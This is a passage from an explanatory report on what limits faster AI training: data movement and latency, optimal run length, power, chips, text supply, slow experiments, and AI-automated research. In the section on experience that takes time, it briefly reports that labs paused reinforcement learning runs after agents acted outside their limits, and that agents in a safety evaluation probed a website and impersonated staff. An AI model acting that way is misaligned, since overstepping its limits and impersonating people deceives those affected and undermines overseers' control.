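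Astra's results weaken that doubt for puzzles, because summaries helped it finish almost every game. The question is still open for jobs. A game takes people a few minutes, and its rules fit on a page. Months of work produce far more to remember, and much of it, such as how a particular client likes things done, is hard to write down or check.

An agent can also save new skills outside the network. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that updates its skills as it plays. It scored 20.54% on the public games for $774, while another skill-updating agent with the same model scored 8.25% for $5,674. Karten attributes most of the difference to the first agent using fewer actions. Skills saved this way could last beyond a session without changing the model's weights.

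Changing the weights during play is also possible, but so far it has taken a lot of trial and error. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying as many actions as it could. Lessons stored in the weights would remain after a session ends, but a network that trains on new material can lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

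## What limits further gains in learning speed

Since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, mostly because developers bought more chips. Each extra chip helps only if it has enough arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. The supply of chips, electricity and text is limited, and faster chips don't shorten the time it takes to collect some kinds of experience.

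### More chips, smaller shares

DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommends training a language model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If a developer makes a model ten times larger, it therefore needs ten times as much text, and training takes a hundred times as much arithmetic. Finishing in the same time requires a hundred times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, each training step has only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

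Chips work less efficiently when each one gets a smaller share of a computation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip moves only about 3d² numbers to and from its memory. If d halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so the chip moves twice as much data per operation. Data sent between chips per operation rises in the same way. As the shares shrink, moving the data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic.

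Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find the scale at which moving data starts to slow training. With H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a model trained at that scale would have about 15 trillion parameters. With batches of 4 million tokens, it would need 75 million steps of a tenth of a second each to finish in three months, whereas Llama 3.1's steps took about six seconds. The largest known run in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that figure grew fivefold each year, it would reach the limit in 2028.

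Faster chips don't necessarily increase the size of the model that can be trained efficiently in a given time. Older A100s could efficiently train a slightly larger model in three months than H100s could, because NVIDIA had improved the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its memory and its links to other chips.

Beyond the efficient limit, more chips still shorten training, though by less and less. Latency, the unavoidable delay in each operation, sets a harder limit:

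largest model = training time × batch size / (80 × layers × delay per multiplication)

The factor of 80 is 20 tokens per parameter times four successive multiplications per layer. With a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, a three-month run can train a model with at most about 400 trillion parameters. That would take around 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding more chips would not allow a larger run.

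Better hardware could raise the efficient limit, but mainly if both the speed of the links and the delays improve:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run in three months |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both changes | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |

NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks are a step towards the third row. Since 2017, delays have improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance, according to Epoch AI.

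Larger batches look more promising, because they reduce the number of steps and give each chip more work per step. The critical batch size grows as models improve, but estimates of its growth rate differ. With the relation that Zhang and colleagues measured, the efficient limit rises to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. With another published relation, it rises to 3 × 10^33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Wider networks with fewer layers would also help, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance such networks lose. Methods like DiLoCo avoid part of the problem by exchanging data less often, at some risk to the quality of the model.

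Even without these changes, training runs may become too expensive before the latency limit matters. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Why a longer run can produce a worse model

A developer who can't add chips could train for longer, but a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If both plan to release a model on the same day, the one who starts later might have the better model.

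Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a constant rate g. A run of length L has to start L years before the release date, so

effective compute = L × e^(−g × L) × constant

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined yearly rate of improvement in algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The combined rate is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, which makes the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in the rates, the range is roughly 6 to 14 months.

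A developer loses little if a training run is somewhat shorter or longer than the best length. By the same formula, a six-month run gets 94% of the effective compute of the best run, while a three-month run gets 67% and an 18-month run gets 70%.

The estimated best length for a training run depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, it would be under five months. *The longest training run* (2022) gives 3.55 years if only hardware improves and 1.22 years if software improves as well. Adding growth in budgets shortened this to 2.5 months, but Epoch AI now gives that less weight because developers can add new chips to a run in progress. They can sometimes add better methods too, as OpenAI did when it modified its Dota 2 system during training. However, Rerun, a version trained from scratch, was stronger, which suggests that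 starting again can produce a better result.

Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. If they then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

Training for longer also eases the data movement problem. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the training time, so extending training from three months to nine raises the H100 limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP.

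### Power, chips and money

That is close to the largest run that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* expects to be possible by the end of the decade. The analysis, from 2024, puts it at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, based on separate estimates for each constraint:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
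| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Electricity looked likely to run short first. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

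By November 2026, the largest data centres were approaching one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. Colossus 2, the largest known site, could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP if all of it worked on one model for nine months at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. Meta's planned Hyperion site could perform about 7 × 10^28 in the same time if it reaches its expected size by January 2028. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 therefore still looks possible, but it would need a much larger site or several working together. A company could also build its own power stations if it planned three to five years ahead. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure to add about 40% to the cost of the chips.

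Chip supply has been a more immediate problem. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and packaging that joins them. Four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, by value, according to Epoch AI. They can't gain much by outbidding other buyers for the rest, so further growth depends on new production capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025.

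*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) reported shortages of advanced processors, memory and data-centre space. Rental prices were rising even for H100-generation chips, which were almost two generations old. But production has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the combined computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

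Chips have become faster partly by using less precise arithmetic, and this source of speed is also running out. AI developers have already gone from 32-bit arithmetic to 8 or 4 bits, and there is little room to go lower.

Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. If a company's compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, and a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute would need all of it in just over three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the top companies still have room to expand, but that total chip production could restrict them within a few years.

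Total production could grow faster if investors paid for it, but spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations by the end of the year, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere. Investors also have to commit earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that developers once needed to rent only modest amounts of compute, whereas further growth requires data centres and chip factories that take years to build.

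### How much text is left

At 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed for training grows more slowly than compute. It rises with the square root of compute, so five times the compute requires 2.2 times the text. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, 34 times as many as Beam used. At Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of nearly 40 tokens per parameter, the same run would need about 1,150 trillion.

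Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Much of that text is poor training material. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. After allowing for quality and repeated use, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The range is so wide that data could be the tightest constraint or hardly a constraint.

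A developer with 100 trillion tokens of good text could train a model on them eight times to reach the 800 trillion needed. Repetition can work, as it did for image networks trained with 90 passes through ImageNet. But a model learns less from later passes, and a large language model can memorise text it sees often.

Synthetic text can relieve a shortage of data, but generating it takes more compute. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as predicting a token. If a model of the same size wrote all the training text, generating it would add at least a third to the compute needed for training, and more in practice because models use hardware less efficiently when generating text. The text also has to contain something new for the model to learn. This is easiest to achieve in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers, and much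 harder in fields where only a person or an experiment can check them.

### Experience that takes time

Faster chips can't speed up the arrival of data from events outside the computer, such as cell growth in a laboratory or next month's sales. If an experiment takes a week, a learner can run at most 52 in a row each year. A hundred laboratories could run 5,200, but still in only 52 rounds, and only results from earlier rounds can guide the choice of later experiments. Training steps impose the same sequential limit, but here each step takes a week.

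People's judgements also take time. If someone spent one minute on each of Beam's 100 million rollouts, reviewing them all would take over 800 years of full-time work. Developers can train a second network to predict people's judgements and use it to score most attempts. The learner may then find answers that score well with the second network but that people would judge to be poor, so people still have to check some of the learner's work.

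A good simulator removes the wait for physical experiments, as it did for walking robots. But building one requires real-world measurements, and a learner can exploit its errors. In fields without a good simulator, learning faster means learning more from each experiment.

Developers may also stop a run. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning runs after their agents acted outside their limits. Faster chips do little to shorten such a pause, since people need time to work out what happened and improve their controls. A two-week pause would extend a four-week reinforcement learning phase like Beam's to six weeks, though the company could use the chips for other work in the meantime. Epoch AI reports a further incident in October 2026, when agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff.

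### Whether AI can speed up its own training

AI agents can already find faster ways to train small models, as the NanoGPT speedrun showed. If better algorithms produced better AI researchers, which then found still better algorithms, progress might keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips.

Evidence from small tests is hard to extend to the largest models. METR notes that most tests of agents' ability to improve training code either don't compare agents with people or compare them with only 8 or 40 hours of human work. An agent may greatly improve a simple program but be unable to improve one that experts have refined for years.

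Work inside AI companies shows some signs of speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Research did not necessarily speed up fourfold, however. METR estimates that model scores at Anthropic rose only 1.9 times as fast as before.

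One reason for the difference could be that research is hard to divide. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test an improvement, probably several times.

AI research is also limited by experiments that have to run in order. If an improvement takes 30 one-day experiments, each based on the one before, it will take 30 days whether a hundred agents work on it or a hundred thousand. Extra agents can try more options each day, and might choose better ones, but they can't start an experiment until the one it depends on has finished.

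Faster training shortens each experiment, so NanoGPT contestants can now test about 30 times as many ideas one after another as they could in 2024. But researchers still have to wait for large runs to test methods that help only at large scale.

Agents also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI agents can share code and results immediately, without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over research, but not to remove the limit on how many agents can usefully work at once.

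Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as standard economic models predict. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later. If it rises more slowly still, automation could make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve NanoGPT training, to see when extra agents stop helping.

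### If compute growth slows

Agents also need chips to run their experiments, so a shortage of compute would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training itself. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this into a model of METR's time horizon. They assumed that

growth in algorithmic efficiency = constant × growth in compute for experiments

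The horizon depends on effective compute, so if compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. If compute growth slowed from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold (the square root of five), the horizon's growth rate would halve. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months, and a tenfold increase would take almost four years instead of two.

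A test of part of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share a training method. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8 times, and a single slope fitted both families well. But most of the horizons were estimated from other tests, and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest language models.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implies. The delay at 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because systems reach a given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the improvement has to happen after the slowdown.

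If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as it may have for the largest Llama models, the delays grow further. AI able to do a person's week-long task with 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The dates are doubtful because they are based on a seven-month doubling time, and METR's later figures show faster growth since 2024. OpenAI's budget may also have changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

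The assumption about algorithms matters more. In the main model, more researchers can't make up for a lack of compute, which rules out the self-accelerating progress that Trammell considers. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, in which halving the growth of compute cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, with OpenAI's staff still growing 1.6-fold a year. AI systems that do research could grow in number much faster than human staff, so the slowdown might be smaller if they could find better algorithms with few large experiments.
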